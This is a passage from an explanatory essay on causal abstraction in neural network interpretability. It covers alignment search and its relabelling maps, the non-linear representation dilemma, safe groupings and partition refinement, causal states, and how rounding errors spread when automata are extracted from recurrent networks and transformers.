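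4. The network runs on the same inputs. A program rotates the layer's activations, overwrites some of the base's coordinates with the source's, rotates the result back, and lets the rest of the network run.
5. Gradient descent, the procedure of many small corrections that also trains networks, adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the target. The network's own weights stay fixed.
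6. After many rounds, the researcher measures interchange-intervention accuracy on swaps that the search has not used.

The first step requires guessing how many coordinates a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes the guess with Boundless DAS, a version that learns the boundaries between the variables' coordinates along with the rotation. During the search each boundary is soft, so a coordinate near it can come partly from the source and partly from the base. Learning the boundaries made the method practical for Alpaca, a language model from 2023.

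The best-known test is hierarchical equality, a task from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or both are mismatched, and no if only one pair matches. For example, a pair of squares and a pair of circles should get a yes. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not shown that they can. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

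Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a simple network until it solved the task perfectly. Distributed alignment search then found a rotation under which the natural algorithm reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that nobody had managed to match the algorithm to sets of unrotated units in this network.

In a second experiment, which also scored 100%, a language model had to judge whether one sentence implied another that differed from it in a single word, as "dog" implies "mammal". The search found a place that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word implies the second", but closer inspection showed that it contained two separate representations, one for each word, from which a later part of the network could compute the relation. In the equality network, by contrast, the representation of "same" did not split into representations of the two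 objects. So a perfect score can show where a swap has the right effect, but not whether the network has already computed the variable at that point or only holds the information needed to compute it.

### Othello: from black and white to mine and yours

Sometimes the researcher's labels need changing. In the board game Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs and flipping each other's. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of Othello moves. A simple probe, which could only add up weighted activations, was poor at telling black discs from white ones, while a more complex probe did well. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention this result as one piece of evidence for non-linear representations.

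Neel Nanda and colleagues then tried other labels. They successfully trained a simple probe to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Shifting the activations along the probe's direction changed the model's predicted moves as if the disc had changed sides, so the model did use this information.

The two labellings contain the same information as long as we know whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. Computing its colour from "this disc is mine" and "Black is to move" therefore requires XNOR, an operation that gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum can compute XNOR, which explains why the simple probe failed with the colour labels and succeeded with "mine" and "yours". The "mine" and "yours" labels also suit the game better, because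 the rules are the same for both players and the model always has to predict a move for the player whose turn it is.

### A circuit that stores its answer early

Geiger, Harding and Icard use the same operation to construct a much harder case, with two circuits for hierarchical equality. The step-by-step circuit computes B₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and B₂, which is 1 if the second pair matches, and outputs XNOR(B₁, B₂). The other circuit computes D₁, which is also 1 if the first pair matches, and D₂, which is the final answer, computed from all four objects at once. It outputs a copy of D₂.

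| First pair | Second pair | D₁ | D₂ | XNOR(D₁, D₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same | Different | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Different | Same | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Different | Different | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, so it is B₂. Keeping D₁ and replacing D₂ with XNOR(D₁, D₂) is a one-to-one change of variables that turns the second circuit into the first. By the theorem on relabelling, every claim about the effect of intervening on B₁ or B₂ is true of the second circuit if we translate the intervention correctly.

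The translation raises doubts. In the third row, only the second pair matches. Setting "the first pair matches" to 1 changes the step-by-step circuit's answer from 0 to 1. In the second circuit, setting D₁ to 1 has no effect on the output, which depends only on D₂. To get the predicted answer, one must also change D₂ to 1. Working out that value requires computing XNOR(D₁, D₂) before the change, then applying XNOR to the result and the new D₁. The person translating the intervention therefore combines the two comparisons, which a gate does in the step-by-step circuit.

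Someone who thinks of causal explanation in terms of control has good grounds to say that the second circuit really runs the steps. The relabelling shows how to manipulate the circuit to get any result that the algorithm predicts, and the manipulations are independent, so one can change B₁ without disturbing B₂. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this as enough for implementation in a minimal sense. They also recognise the strong intuition that the circuit doesn't run the steps, and attribute it to a difference between implementing an algorithm and having that algorithm explain the circuit's success.

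The circuits support that intuition, because the second circuit still gives all the right answers if we remove D₁, whereas the step-by-step circuit fails without B₁. Relabelling with XNOR is not itself the problem, since XNOR also links the two ways of labelling the discs in Othello. But in Othello, the new label was the one that the model's later layers depended on in a simple way. In the second circuit, the output already just copies D₂, and the relabelling replaces D₂ with something that no part of the circuit reads.

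### Any network can match any algorithm

If an XNOR can add a missing step, a more complicated relabelling can add a whole algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is possible for almost any network. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite texts and of all digital images.
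- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer, so each layer keeps all the information about the input.
- From every layer, the network can still reach every output, given a suitable hidden state.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a unit of its own, in an order that fits the algorithm's steps, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

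These assumptions imply that, for any algorithm that solves the task, some relabelling of each layer makes the algorithm match the network on every interchange intervention. The second and third are the most open to challenge. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds with probability one for a transformer, the standard design for language models, if its weights are random and its arithmetic is infinitely precise. They concede that the third can fail in theory, but point to evidence that real language models can produce all their outputs.

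The network for the larger number shows how such a relabelling works. Algorithm A, which compares the inputs and returns the larger, had an interchange-intervention accuracy of 6.7%. With whole numbers from 1 to 10 there are 100 possible inputs, each with a different hidden state. Let the first new variable be A's comparison, and let the second be a serial number that identifies the input. For the base (3, 5) and the source (9, 5), the swap combines the comparison "the first is larger" with the serial number of (3, 5). No input produces that combination, since 5 is larger than 3, so we can choose which hidden state it stands for. If we choose (1, 1, 4), the network outputs ½(1 + 1 + 4) = 3, which is A's answer. If we make a similar choice for every other input, with a different hidden state each time, A scores 100% without any change to the network's weights.

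The relabelling is built by looking up, for each new combination, a hidden state that produces the output the algorithm predicts. These must be states the network never reaches by itself, because the states it does reach already stand for ordinary combinations and a relabelling can't use a state twice. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting, since it requires perfect knowledge of the network and of every hidden state.

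A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone would find one by accident. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran distributed alignment search with three kinds of map. The first used the units as they are, the second used a rotation, and the third used a reversible neural network, which can bend and stretch the space of activations and still be run backwards. For a layer of 16 units, a rotation has 120 adjustable numbers, while a reversible network can have as many as its designer chooses.

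They first repeated the hierarchical-equality experiment on networks with three layers of 16 units. With rotations, the natural algorithm matched the early layers well but the third layer much worse, which looked like evidence about where the network makes its comparisons. With the reversible network, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. They then tried untrained networks with random weights, and the most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy.

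The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it chooses the name accordingly. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters and came from Pythia, a set of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Only the two largest learned the task, yet the algorithm matched untrained models of every size at 100%. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Random weights still preserve enough information about the sentence for a powerful map to compute the answer, so the score mostly measures what the map can do.

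As training went on, simpler maps were enough to match the algorithm to the network. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A reversible network with eight layers gave a nearly perfect match from the start, while those with one or two layers did so only later in training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly along with the model's own performance and came close to 100% only at the end. This suggests that training brings the relevant information into a simpler form, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so even a rotation may learn part of the answer.

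### Rocks, walls and automata

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem before anyone searched for algorithms in neural networks. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if implementing a program only requires a mapping from physical states to the program's states, then nearly everything implements nearly every program. Suppose a rock warms from 20.1 to 20.2, then 20.3 degrees. If we label these temperatures (3, 5), (0, 2, 8) and 5, then by this standard the rock has run the network that computes the larger of two numbers. Searle claimed that, under a loose enough mapping, the wall behind him was running a word processor.

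David Chalmers answered in the 1990s that a mapping must meet two requirements, and a rock that warms up meets neither. The mapping must fit what would have happened otherwise as well as what did happen. If the rock had started in the state labelled (9, 5), for example, it would have had to end in the state labelled 9. A program's state usually has several parts, and each must also correspond to a separate part of the physical system, with the same causal relations between them.

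The theorem of Sutter and colleagues is harder to dismiss than Putnam's claim, and Geiger, Harding and Icard treat it as a stronger triviality argument. Its mappings correctly predict the effects of interventions and give each of the algorithm's variables a separate place in the relabelled network. Chalmers's second requirement excludes much less when a freely chosen relabelling determines what the parts are. The theorem is still narrower than Putnam's claim because it applies only to systems that solve the task, which excludes objects such as rocks.

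### Which relabellings to allow

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Apart from convenience, the reason is that each unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, so the network can directly use any information that a weighted sum can extract. Research using linear maps has also produced results on arithmetic, factual recall, syntax and many other topics. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model represents a causal variable non-linearly.

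Smaller networks do provide such cases. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a series of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the series as a magnitude, in layers like an onion's. A researcher who allowed only rotations would have missed this. Concluding from research limited to rotations that networks represent things linearly would also be circular, because the method can't find anything else.

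Using a linear map does not guarantee that a match is genuine either. The misleading hypothesis about a + b in the previous section scored 100%, although it involved only a sum and a difference, which amount to a rotation by 45 degrees and a change of scale. Even with linear maps, several algorithms can fit one network equally well.

A second option is to allow any map but penalise complex ones. Researchers who use probes have long argued about how to do this, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. They have tried measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. This is the dilemma in their title, since linear maps may miss what is there and unrestricted maps find whatever one looks for. Complexity is also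 a poor guide in small cases. The maps in the Othello and two-circuit examples each consist of one XNOR, but only the Othello map helps explain how the system works.

One check that takes little compute is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the algorithm matches the copy as well as it matches the trained network, the match is no evidence about what the trained network learned. On the name task, this check would rule out the eight-layer maps but not the result for rotations.

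The third option is to require that the map also work on cases that weren't used to find it. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map did well on new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low when they used one set of names for the search and a different set for the test. The answer key for algorithm A has the same weakness. It covers only whole numbers up to 10, so it has no entry for (11, 4), while the rule that the gap is y₁ + y₂ works for every pair of positive numbers.

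Geiger, Harding and Icard reply mainly that researchers almost never want to explain only the behaviour they have already observed. Researchers also want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, and a relabelling that has little to do with how the system works won't help with that. For example, if a child really compares each pair separately, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces in the second pair. As evidence from language models, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others, who found variables using only linear maps and could then predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. In one such task, the model must judge whether a price lies between two limits, and the altered version might give the price in Turkish lira.

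Geiger, Harding and Icard also claim that Sutter and colleagues found the maps guaranteed by the theorem strikingly hard to learn. This is true of one algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. It stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small. But in the name task, the search found perfect matches to untrained models. The reply is therefore stronger if it rests on the failure with new names rather than on the difficulty of finding a map.

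Generalisation is also a limited test. The result depends on which cases count as new, as the difference between new sentences and new names shows. The test also can't distinguish the two circuits on their original task, because the relabelling with XNOR is correct for every possible input, which leaves no new inputs to test. It could distinguish them only on a different task, or after damage or retraining.

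None of this requires the permitted maps to be linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect that researchers will have to deal with more complex shapes that arise naturally in trained models, citing Karkada and colleagues (2026) and Wurgaft and colleagues (2026). They suggest that the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks and from one task to another. Sutter and colleagues similarly recommend using linear maps where there is independent reason to think that a network represents the variable linearly, and otherwise reporting how the accuracy changes with the complexity of the map.

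## Grouping values and variables

Grouping treats several values or variables as one. Unlike relabelling, which can always be undone, grouping loses the information about which of them was present. The description is shorter because it leaves this information out.

Geiger and colleagues define two kinds of grouping. A variable merge sorts the variables into groups and replaces each group with a single variable, whose values are all the combinations of the members' values. In the network for the larger of two numbers, merging y₁ and y₂ gives one variable with values such as (0, 2) and (4, 0). This keeps all the numbers, but we can no longer set the two units separately. A value merge keeps the variables and sorts their values into classes. Treating (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 3) as the single value 4 turns the merged pair into the gap. Geiger and colleagues show that we can break down every constructive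 abstraction map into leaving out some variables, merging others, and then merging values.

In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) illustrate both kinds of grouping with the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a meal. Someone who counts calories merges the three amounts into one variable and then treats all meals with the same value of 4C + 9F + 4P as equal, so 5 grams of carbohydrate count the same as 5 grams of protein. Xia and Bareinboim also require that no variable outside a group lie between two of its members. If we merged x₁ with the output z, for example, y₁ would be both an effect and a cause of the merged variable. Geiger and colleagues allow models with such loops.

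### Quotients and subsets

Mathematicians call the set of classes that a grouping produces a quotient. Taking a subset also makes a set smaller, but by keeping some members and discarding the rest. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, a 2022 post by Erik Jenner, compares a subset to a chapter of a book and a quotient to a summary. A chapter gives the exact wording of one part of the book and no information about the rest, whereas a summary gives a little information about the whole book but not the exact wording of any part.

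A researcher who works out one circuit of a network in detail is studying a subset. A researcher who instead divides the whole network into modules and describes only how they interact is working with a quotient. Jenner thought that most research at the time was closer to the first approach, and wanted more of the second. The two approaches coincide when the circuit covers nearly everything the network does, as in a small network that researchers reverse-engineered after it learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock).

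The post also suggests, as a vague intuition, that subsets of a network explain its exact outputs on a few inputs, while quotients predict some property of the output on many inputs. One reader replied that the reverse can be true, because a small part of a network may filter all sorts of inputs and a high-level model may hold only within a limited range. The small network supports the second point, since the gap-and-sum algorithm groups values across the whole hidden layer but gives exact answers only for positive inputs.

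### When values may share a class

A grouping is safe if any two values in the same class lead to the same class downstream, whatever values the other variables have. Xia and Bareinboim call this the abstract invariance condition. For a system that moves from state to state, we can write it as:

if τ(v) = τ(v′), then τ(f(v)) = τ(f(v′))

Here v and v′ are two states, f is the rule for one step, and τ gives the class of a state. If the system involves chance, the equation must hold for every outcome of the random factors. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a coarser model can be used to answer every question about interventions correctly if and only if the detailed model, or another with all the same probabilities, meets this condition.

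In a safe grouping, we can find which class follows a given class by applying the detailed rule to any of its members and seeing which class the result belongs to.

The gap passes this test, because y₁ and y₂ affect the output only through their total. "Which input is larger" fails, because it puts (4, 0) and (1, 0) in one class even though they lead to different outputs for the same y₃. This is why the algorithm that compares the inputs failed its swaps.

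A coarser model fitted to observations can be wrong even when the grouping is safe. Xia and Bareinboim describe an imaginary cancer drug that patients take in two doses. It helps only patients from wealthy backgrounds who take both. Merging the doses into "full treatment" and "anything less" is safe, because one dose does no more than none. Wealthy patients are much more likely to take both doses. About 85% of patients who choose the full treatment recover, but only 50% of all patients would recover if doctors gave everyone both doses. A coarser model that leaves out wealth, with rules fitted to the patients' own choices, matches every observation but predicts that 85% would recover if everyone got the full treatment. Building the rules from the detailed model gives the correct 50%.

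A grouping can also be needlessly fine. Geiger and colleagues connect value merging with an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It is misleading to say that the bird pecks at a crimson target because it is crimson, since this suggests that the bird would ignore a scarlet one. Merging all shades of red gives a better explanation and is safe, because the bird responds to them all in the same way.

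### Finding the coarsest safe grouping

For a system with a limited number of states, a simple procedure finds the safe grouping with the fewest classes. Computer scientists call it partition refinement, and Edward Moore published a version in 1956 for finding the smallest machine with a given behaviour. It works backwards from the outputs:

1. Put two states in the same class if they have the same output.
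2. Look at where the members of each class go next. If their successors are in different classes, split the class accordingly.
3. Repeat the second step until no class needs splitting.

Suppose a counter goes from 0 to 5 and then returns to 0, and its output shows only whether the number is even or odd. The first step gives the classes {0, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5}. The counter always moves from one class to the other, so the procedure stops with these two classes.

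Now suppose that the output shows only whether the number is 0. The first step gives {0} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The successor of 5 is 0, while the other members of the large class have successors within it, so we put 5 in its own class. We then separate 4, because it is the only remaining member whose successor is 5. The same reasoning separates 3 and then 2, which leaves 1 alone, so all six states remain separate.

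| Question about the counter | Classes after the first step | Final classes |
|---|---|---|
| Is it even? | {0, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5} | {0, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5} |
| Is it a multiple of 3? | {0, 3}, {1, 2, 4, 5} | {0, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 5} |
| Is it 0? | {0}, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {0}, {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} |

The counter is the same in each case and all three questions have yes-or-no answers, so how coarse a description can be depends on what someone wants to know about the system. Even a simple question may require a detailed description. If nobody asks about any output, all six states can be grouped into one class, but this grouping is one of the two useless abstractions that Jenner's research agenda had to exclude.

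No safe grouping is coarser than the final one, because the procedure makes only unavoidable splits. It first separates states with different outputs. It then separates two states only if they lead to different outputs after the same number of steps. Any description that put two such states in one class would get one of those outputs wrong.

The result is less informative for a network that gives an output only at the end. If we treat each hidden state as a single unit, the coarsest safe grouping labels each state with the answer it will lead to. In the small network, (0, 2, 8), (2, 0, 8) and (1, 1, 8) all get the label 5, and so does the input (3, 5). These labels contain no information about how the network finds the answer.

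The algorithm appears only when we require separate variables. If the pair (y₁, y₂) is one variable and y₃ is another, two pairs may share a class only if they give the same output for every value of y₃. The coarsest safe grouping of the pairs is therefore by their total, which is the gap. With whole-number inputs from 1 to 10, the gap has ten possible values, from 0 to 9. Asking only whether the output is above 4 reduces the number of classes only from ten to eight, assuming any gap may occur with any sum. We can merge the gaps 7, 8 and 9, because the answer for them is always yes. Every smaller gap needs its own class, because for any two of them, some value of the sum makes the answer yes for one and no for the other.

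### Causal states

Grouping also applies to histories. Suppose the counter outputs 1 when its state is 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. It then produces the sequence 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and so on. Someone who sees only these outputs can't observe the counter's state, but can group the histories that lead to the same future outputs.

This is the basic idea of computational mechanics, a theory James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989. Two histories belong to the same class, or "causal state", if they give the same probabilities for every possible continuation. The grouping is safe by definition, since two histories in the same class still share a class after the same next symbol. The counter's sequence has six causal states, one for each number of zeros since the last 1, so the theory recovers the counter's six states. If we grouped histories only by the next symbol, we would get two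 classes, because the next symbol is 0 in five of the six causal states.

Language models are trained to predict the next symbol, so they might keep only the coarser grouping. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on sequences from random processes with known hidden states. For each history, they calculated a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Histories with the same belief state assign the same probability to every possible future, so they also share a causal state.

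A linear map from the transformers' activations closely recovered the belief states, even for a process where they form a fractal pattern. It also separated histories that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. So the transformers contained finer distinctions than their training task directly required. But the linear map is a probe, so interventions would be needed to test whether the transformers used these distinctions.

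### Setting total cholesterol to medium

An unsafe grouping makes some interventions ambiguous. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this with invented numbers for total cholesterol, the sum of harmful LDL and protective HDL. In their example, each kind is either high or low, and the total is medium if exactly one is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
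|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

The rate in the whole imaginary population is about 48%. Setting total cholesterol to medium can therefore lower the risk or raise it, depending on how someone does it. Spirtes and Scheines consider describing the effect by giving the whole range of possible results, averaging them using assumed probabilities for the underlying settings, or answering "can't tell". They think giving just one of the possible results is misleading. Yet a randomised trial does this, because its result depends on the particular drug or diet, and the trial would not show that another one could have the opposite effect.

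Sometimes a different grouping solves the problem. In a simpler version by Xia and Bareinboim, the risk is 90% if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 10% in every other case. The sum of the two is again unsafe, but LDL minus HDL is safe because it merges only "both low" and "both high", which carry the same risk. In the table, all four combinations have different risks, so we can't safely merge any of them.

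Spirtes and Scheines also change their example so that the risk of heart disease is 10%, 30% or 80% for a low, medium or high total, whichever kind of cholesterol is high. The total is now a safe variable for predicting heart disease. In observations, anyone who knows the total learns nothing more about the risk from the separate levels. But high HDL also raises the probability of another disease from 20% to 90%, so setting the total to medium still has no single effect on that disease. As with the counter, whether the grouping is safe depends on the outcome.

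### Averaging over the lost detail

Often no useful grouping is completely safe, or nobody knows the detailed model well enough to check. For these cases, *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) develops a form of averaging. In its "projected abstractions", setting a merged variable means choosing at random among the detailed settings it covers. The random choice stands in for the information lost in the grouping.

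The example has two insurance companies and three plans. A claim succeeds 90% of the time under plans 1 and 3, but only 10% of the time under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, so an analyst merges them. Half of each company's customers have plan 3. At the first company, 40% of customers have plan 1 and 10% have plan 2. At the second, these two shares are reversed.

By default, the choice among the original values in a merged value follows their usual proportions, given the variable's parents. For a customer of the first company, "cheap" means plan 1 80% of the time, so the chance that a claim succeeds is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. For a customer of the second company, it is 26%.

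In the detailed model, the company affects a claim only through the plan. The coarser model also needs a direct link from the company to the claim, because the company is evidence about which cheap plan the customer has. Xia and Bareinboim tested how much such links matter on images of coloured digits, grouping the images into "light" and "dark". A model without the extra link kept giving wrong answers however much data it had. With the link, the errors shrank as the data grew and were smaller than those of a model that used the full images.

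In a second experiment, models generated images under different interventions. In the data, zeros were usually red and fives were usually cyan. A correct model should therefore produce zeros of every colour when someone sets the digit to 0, and cyan zeros when someone changes what would have been a five into a zero. An earlier method did this fairly well when it represented each image with 16 numbers, but failed with a single bit. The new method succeeded even with one bit, by sampling the missing details.

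Xia and Bareinboim prove that their construction gives consistent answers to every question about the coarser variables, but those answers depend on the chosen proportions. If the first company began to sell mostly plan 2, the figure of 74% would be wrong, even though the three plans had not changed.

A further difficulty arises when a network involves no chance. With the inputs 3 and 5, the pair (y₁, y₂) is certain to be (0, 2), so we can't use the usual proportions to choose a pair if someone sets the comparison to "the first is larger". We would have to draw the pair from other inputs. With whole numbers from 1 to 10, copying the pair from a random input whose first number is larger gives an output between 4.5 and 8.5, with an average of about 5.8. We can use this average as the intervention's result, but it depends partly on how often each gap occurs among the chosen inputs.

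### Merging neurons and keeping the range

Keeping the whole range of possible results is sometimes better, because a range can support a proof. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to find which parts of an image are enough to determine a network's classification. A set of pixels is a "sufficient explanation" if the classification stays the same when those pixels keep their values and the others vary within given limits. Proving this for a large network takes a lot of computation, and finding a set with no unnecessary pixels requires attempting the proof again for each pixel.

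Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation by merging neurons that behave similarly on the inputs in question, such as neurons whose activations all stay close to 1. Merging introduces errors, so the merged network gives a range for each class that is wide enough to contain the original network's result. If the bottom of the predicted class's range is at or above the top of every other range, the pixels are sufficient in the merged network. Bassan and colleagues prove that the pixels are then also sufficient in the original network.

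The converse does not hold, as a toy network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and two classes shows. On the input (0, 1, 1) it predicts class 2. (The example simplifies how the ranges combine.)

| Inputs kept fixed | Hidden neurons | Range for class 1 | Range for class 2 | Enough to prove class 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third | All separate | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | Yes |
| Second and third | All three merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Yes |
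| Third only | All three merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | No, the ranges overlap |
| Third only | Two merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Yes |

The third input is enough by itself, but the program can't prove this using the coarsest network. When ranges overlap like this, the program looks for an input that seems to change the classification and tries it on the original network. If the classification changes there too, the pixel under test has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. Like partition refinement, this method starts with a coarse grouping and splits it only where necessary.

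Bassan and colleagues tested the method on networks that classify handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. The average time for an explanation fell by 41% for the digits (from 208 to 122 seconds), 36% for the photographs (from 1,838 to 1,181) and 56% for the signs (from 23,504 to 10,235). Given enough time, the method finds the same explanation as a search on the full network. Two popular methods that test sample images instead of proving sufficiency gave sufficient explanations for at most a quarter of the images.

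The guarantee covers which pixels are sufficient, not the steps of the network's computation. The program also regroups neurons for each image and each set of fixed pixels, because neurons that behave alike near one image may behave differently near another. A merged neuron therefore has no fixed meaning across images, so it can't serve as a named variable in an algorithm.

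## Rounding numerical values

Rounding groups numbers that are close together, and these usually lead to nearly equal results but rarely to identical ones. A rounded description therefore usually breaks the commuting condition by a small amount. Whether that matters depends on what the rest of the computation does with the difference.

### Adding numbers rounded to tens

In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the detailed model adds two whole numbers, and the coarser model adds only multiples of ten. The abstraction map rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 12 and 25, the exact sum is 37, which rounds down to 30, and the coarser model also gets 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 and 25, the exact sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the coarser model still gets 30.

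The two results differ exactly when the last digits add up to ten or more, so that a 1 carries into the tens. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. If all pairs are equally likely, the coarser model is 10 too low 45% of the time, so its expected error is 4.5.

The average makes the error look like a slight blur, but the error is never 4.5. It is always 0 or 10, and the last digits determine which. The coarser model has lost a piece of the algorithm, the carry, and a single yes-or-no variable for the carry would make it exact. The errors also all go in the same direction, so they add up. For ten numbers, the expected error is 9 × 4.5 = 40.5. (Low-precision sums also occur inside language models, as a later section describes.)

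### How errors spread

Suppose a computation has many steps and the description rounds after each one. Let L be the most by which a step can stretch the difference between two states, a number that mathematicians call the Lipschitz constant, and let ε be the most that each rounding can add. After one step the error is at most ε. The next step can stretch this to Lε, and the next rounding adds another ε. After n steps the error is at most

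ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.01, the limits are:

| Stretch per step | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.5 | 0.01 | Just under 0.02 | Just under 0.02 |
| L = 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| L = 2 | 0.01 | 10.23 | 10,485.75 |

The total rounding error stays below 0.02 if each step halves differences, because old errors fade quickly, but if each step doubles differences, the earliest rounding error dominates the later ones.

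These are worst cases, and the true error is often much smaller. Suppose a network computes the larger of two numbers, and each input is off by up to 0.1. Each hidden unit may then be off by up to 0.2. The output is half the sum of three hidden units, so the bound on its error is 0.3. But the larger of two positive numbers can't change by more than 0.1 if neither number does. The bound is three times too high because it ignores how the hidden units are related. An error in the smaller input raises one active unit and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels in the output.

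### Decisions with a margin

Many networks end in a choice, and a rounding error is harmless if it leaves the choice unchanged. When the choice depends on whether the output is above a threshold, rounding is safe if the output's distance from the threshold, called the margin, exceeds the error. When the network picks the highest of several scores and each score may be off by up to e, rounding is safe if the highest score leads the second highest by more than 2e.

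The "and" network from the section on relabelling shows how much this can vary between inputs. Rounding its weights of 0.94 and 0.34 to 0.9 and 0.3 has these effects (a positive output means "true"):

| Input | Original output | Output with rounded weights | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.80 | −1.80 | Still false |
| (0, 1) | −1.20 | −1.20 | Still false |
| (1, 0) | −0.52 | −0.60 | Still false |
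| (1, 1) | 0.08 | 0.00 | Changes from true to false |

The error is 0.08 on both (1, 0) and (1, 1). It doesn't change the network's answer on (1, 0), where the margin is 0.52, but it makes the network get the one "true" case, (1, 1), wrong because the margin there is only 0.08.

Rounding can also remove errors. Suppose a network's state represents a whole number but is off by up to 0.1. Rounding to the nearest whole number recovers the intended value exactly. A description that rounds after every step accumulates no error, as long as the network's states stay close to whole numbers. If the states slowly drift, they will round to a neighbouring value on a long enough input, and the description will be wrong.

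### Turning recurrent networks into automata

Researchers have long used this kind of rounding to extract finite automata from recurrent networks, which update a hidden state after each symbol they read. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. For example, two states are enough to record whether a sequence has contained an even or odd number of 1s. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1996 paper by Omlin and Giles as an early example of extracting rules from recurrent networks.

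The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on many sequences and record its hidden state after each symbol.
2. Group hidden states that are close together, either by cutting each unit's range into intervals or by using a clustering program.
3. For each group and each symbol, record which group the network moves to next.
4. Merge groups that behave identically, using partition refinement.

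Cutting each unit's range into intervals soon becomes impractical, because 20 units with only two intervals each give over a million possible groups. Clustering avoids this by making groups only where the network's states lie.

Either way, the third step can show that the commuting condition fails. Two hidden states in the same group may move to different groups after the same symbol, which gives the table two conflicting entries. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) addresses such conflicts when extracting automata that also produce an output at each step. Its method trains the network so that nearby hidden states are likely to play the same role. If a cluster still has conflicting outputs or destinations for one symbol, the program tries to split it.

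In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) use the network as the teacher in L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton from two kinds of question. The first is whether a given sequence belongs to the language, which they determine by having the network classify it. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct. Nobody can check this by trying every possible sequence, so they compare the automaton with a rounded version of the network. When the two disagree about a sequence, the original network's classification shows whether the automaton is wrong and has to change, or the rounding was too coarse and has to become finer. The method thus adds detail only where a disagreement requires it, and they report accurate automata even for networks with large hidden states.

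*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies the same idea to transformers, which don't carry a single hidden state from one symbol to the next. The transformers were trained on sequences of up to 32 symbols and tested on sequences of 100. They learned six simple formal languages well enough to generalise, and the method extracted the correct automaton for all six. On parity, the task of tracking whether the number of 1s is odd or even, the transformer itself failed to generalise to longer sequences.

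### From clusters to programs

An automaton's table can still be too long to understand. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a system called MIPS that turns such tables into short Python programs. MIPS first searches for the smallest recurrent network that learns a task perfectly. The network's weights usually look random, partly because many relabellings of the hidden state leave the outputs unchanged. MIPS therefore relabels the hidden state to make the rules simpler before rounding weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.

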